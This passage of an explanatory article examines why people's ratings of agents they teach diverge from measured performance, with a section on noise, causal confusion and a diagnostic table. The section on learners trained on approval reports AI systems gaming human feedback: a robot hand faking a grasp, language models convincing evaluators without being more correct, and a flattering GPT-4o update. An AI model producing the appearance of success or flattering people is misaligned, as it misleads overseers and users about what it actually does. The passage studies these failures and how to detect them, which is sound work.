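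Two further experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. In both experiments, participants' ratings of the program did not differ by how much feedback they gave. Both groups thought the program became more accurate over the rounds, whereas participants in the face experiment thought their detector became less accurate, although its accuracy was also constant.

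A teacher can therefore think a system has improved when it hasn't changed. Pride in their own teaching doesn't explain this, because people who gave no feedback, and had no reason to expect any change, saw the same improvement. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people come to accept a program's reasoning when the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, as it was when participants judged which words had mattered most. They acknowledge that the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much the program explained.

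Other research suggests that giving people control can raise their ratings. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study of a program that recommended academic papers, in which people who could adjust its settings found the same recommendations more relevant. They also cite evidence that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Both findings concern control, so they don't show that effort itself raises ratings. Teaching an agent involves control, effort and repeated exposure to errors, some of which may raise ratings while others lower them.

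To measure the net effect, researchers could pair each teacher with an observer who watches recordings of the same test runs but does no teaching. If the teacher predicts that the car will finish seven of ten new tracks and the observer predicts five, the runs they watched can't explain the difference. A consistent difference across many pairs would show that teaching changes people's predictions. Comparing both sets of predictions with the scored runs would show whether teachers or observers were more accurate.

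### Learners trained on approval

When an agent learns from human ratings, training rewards whatever raises its predicted rating. If raters can't tell a real success from an apparent one, both earn the same reward, so the agent may learn to produce only the appearance of success, especially if that is easier.

In the best-known example, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in 2024. After training for human approval, the models more often convinced time-pressed evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, and partly blamed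 a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The learner can go wrong even when raters have a clear view, because the program that predicts their ratings can be affected by *causal confusion*. If every run that people preferred was also short, for example, the program may predict high ratings for other runs just because they are short. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers found this problem in three robot-learning tasks, even when people had compared a large number of runs.

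This cause can't explain a gap in every study. The racing cars learned by copying demonstrations, without any ratings. At most, their teachers selected for appearance by submitting a version that had looked good. Agents such as the simulated cheetahs, which laypeople taught by marking clips, are more susceptible to this problem because they kept training on predicted ratings after their teachers had left.

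If the predicted rating keeps rising during training while an independent measure levels off or falls, this suggests that the agent is learning to get high ratings without getting better at the task. For the robot hand, the independent measure could be the view from a second camera or the force on its fingers. This measure should not be used in training, or the agent may learn to score well on it without doing the task.

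### When the score is at fault

A teacher's rating can differ from the score without being wrong. The racing-car score measures only how much track the car covers and how quickly, so a teacher who gives a high rating to a slow, smooth car may be judging comfort or safety instead.

In 2011, Fiebrink and colleagues studied people who were training computers to recognise gestures, many of them for musical performance. These users cared about accuracy, but also about qualities such as unexpectedness, which a composer may want even though it counts as error in an accuracy test. Wu and colleagues note that participants still took high accuracy on held-back examples as reliable evidence that a model was working well.

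This explanation can excuse any mistaken rating after the fact, so researchers should name the missing quality and measure it. If teachers are responding to smoothness, then among cars of equal speed, they should give higher ratings to those that make fewer sudden steering movements, and observers who don't know which system produced each car should agree with the teachers' ratings. Even if teachers prefer smooth driving, a teacher who expects a car to finish eight of ten new tracks is wrong if it finishes three.

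The gap may also be noise. Unreliable measures weaken the correlation between ratings and robustness even when teachers judge well:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores).

Suppose the true correlation between teachers' judgments and their agents' robustness is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.6 for the ratings and 0.9 for the robustness scores. The expected correlation between ratings and scores is then 0.6 × √0.54 = 0.44. A study with 17 teachers would find a statistically significant correlation only about four times in ten. A nonsignificant result could be misread as evidence that teachers can't judge their agents.

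Coarse rating scales usually add little error. Rounding an opinion to the nearest whole point adds a variance of about 1/12. In the racing-car study, teachers' predictions for unseen tracks had a variance of about 4, so rounding could account for only about 2% of it. Differences in what people mean by "5" probably matter much more. However, a scale is too coarse when most people choose the top one or two points, because a better agent then has little room to score higher.

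One sign of noise is that people change their answers when they rate the same recorded runs again a few days later. Recruiting more teachers would make the estimated correlation more precise, but in this example the estimate would settle near 0.44, below the true 0.6. To bring it closer to 0.6, researchers need more reliable measures, such as the average of several ratings of the same car.

### A diagnostic table

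Several of these causes can operate at once. It makes sense to check for noise and missing qualities first, because they may explain the difference without any misjudgement. The next step is to compare the runs each teacher watched with the runs the researchers scored. It is worth asking what the agent learned or how teaching affected the teacher only after these checks.

| Possible cause | Sign that it is at work | Remedy |
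|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same person rates the same runs differently a few days later | Recruit more teachers, have each judge several agents more than once, and ask for countable predictions |
| A quality the score omits | Independent observers share the teacher's preference, and a measure of that quality predicts the ratings | Add the quality to the score, and ask about it separately |
| Too few or too similar tests | Ratings follow the runs the teacher watched but not the scored runs | Show more runs, from varied starts and in several environments |
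| Compounding error | The agent drives well until a jolt, then drifts further off course | Demonstrate recoveries, and correct the agent in situations it reaches by itself |
| Causal confusion | The agent does better when researchers hide one of its inputs | Remove the misleading input, or ask the teacher about cases that separate the cues |
| Local fixes | Later versions improve where the teacher corrected them but not in unseen environments | Test every version on a fixed, varied set of environments before keeping it |
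| Teaching changes the judge | Teachers and observers rate the same runs differently | Collect ratings from people who did not teach the agent |
| Training on approval | Predicted ratings rise while an independent measure does not | Give raters a better view, and keep one measure out of training |
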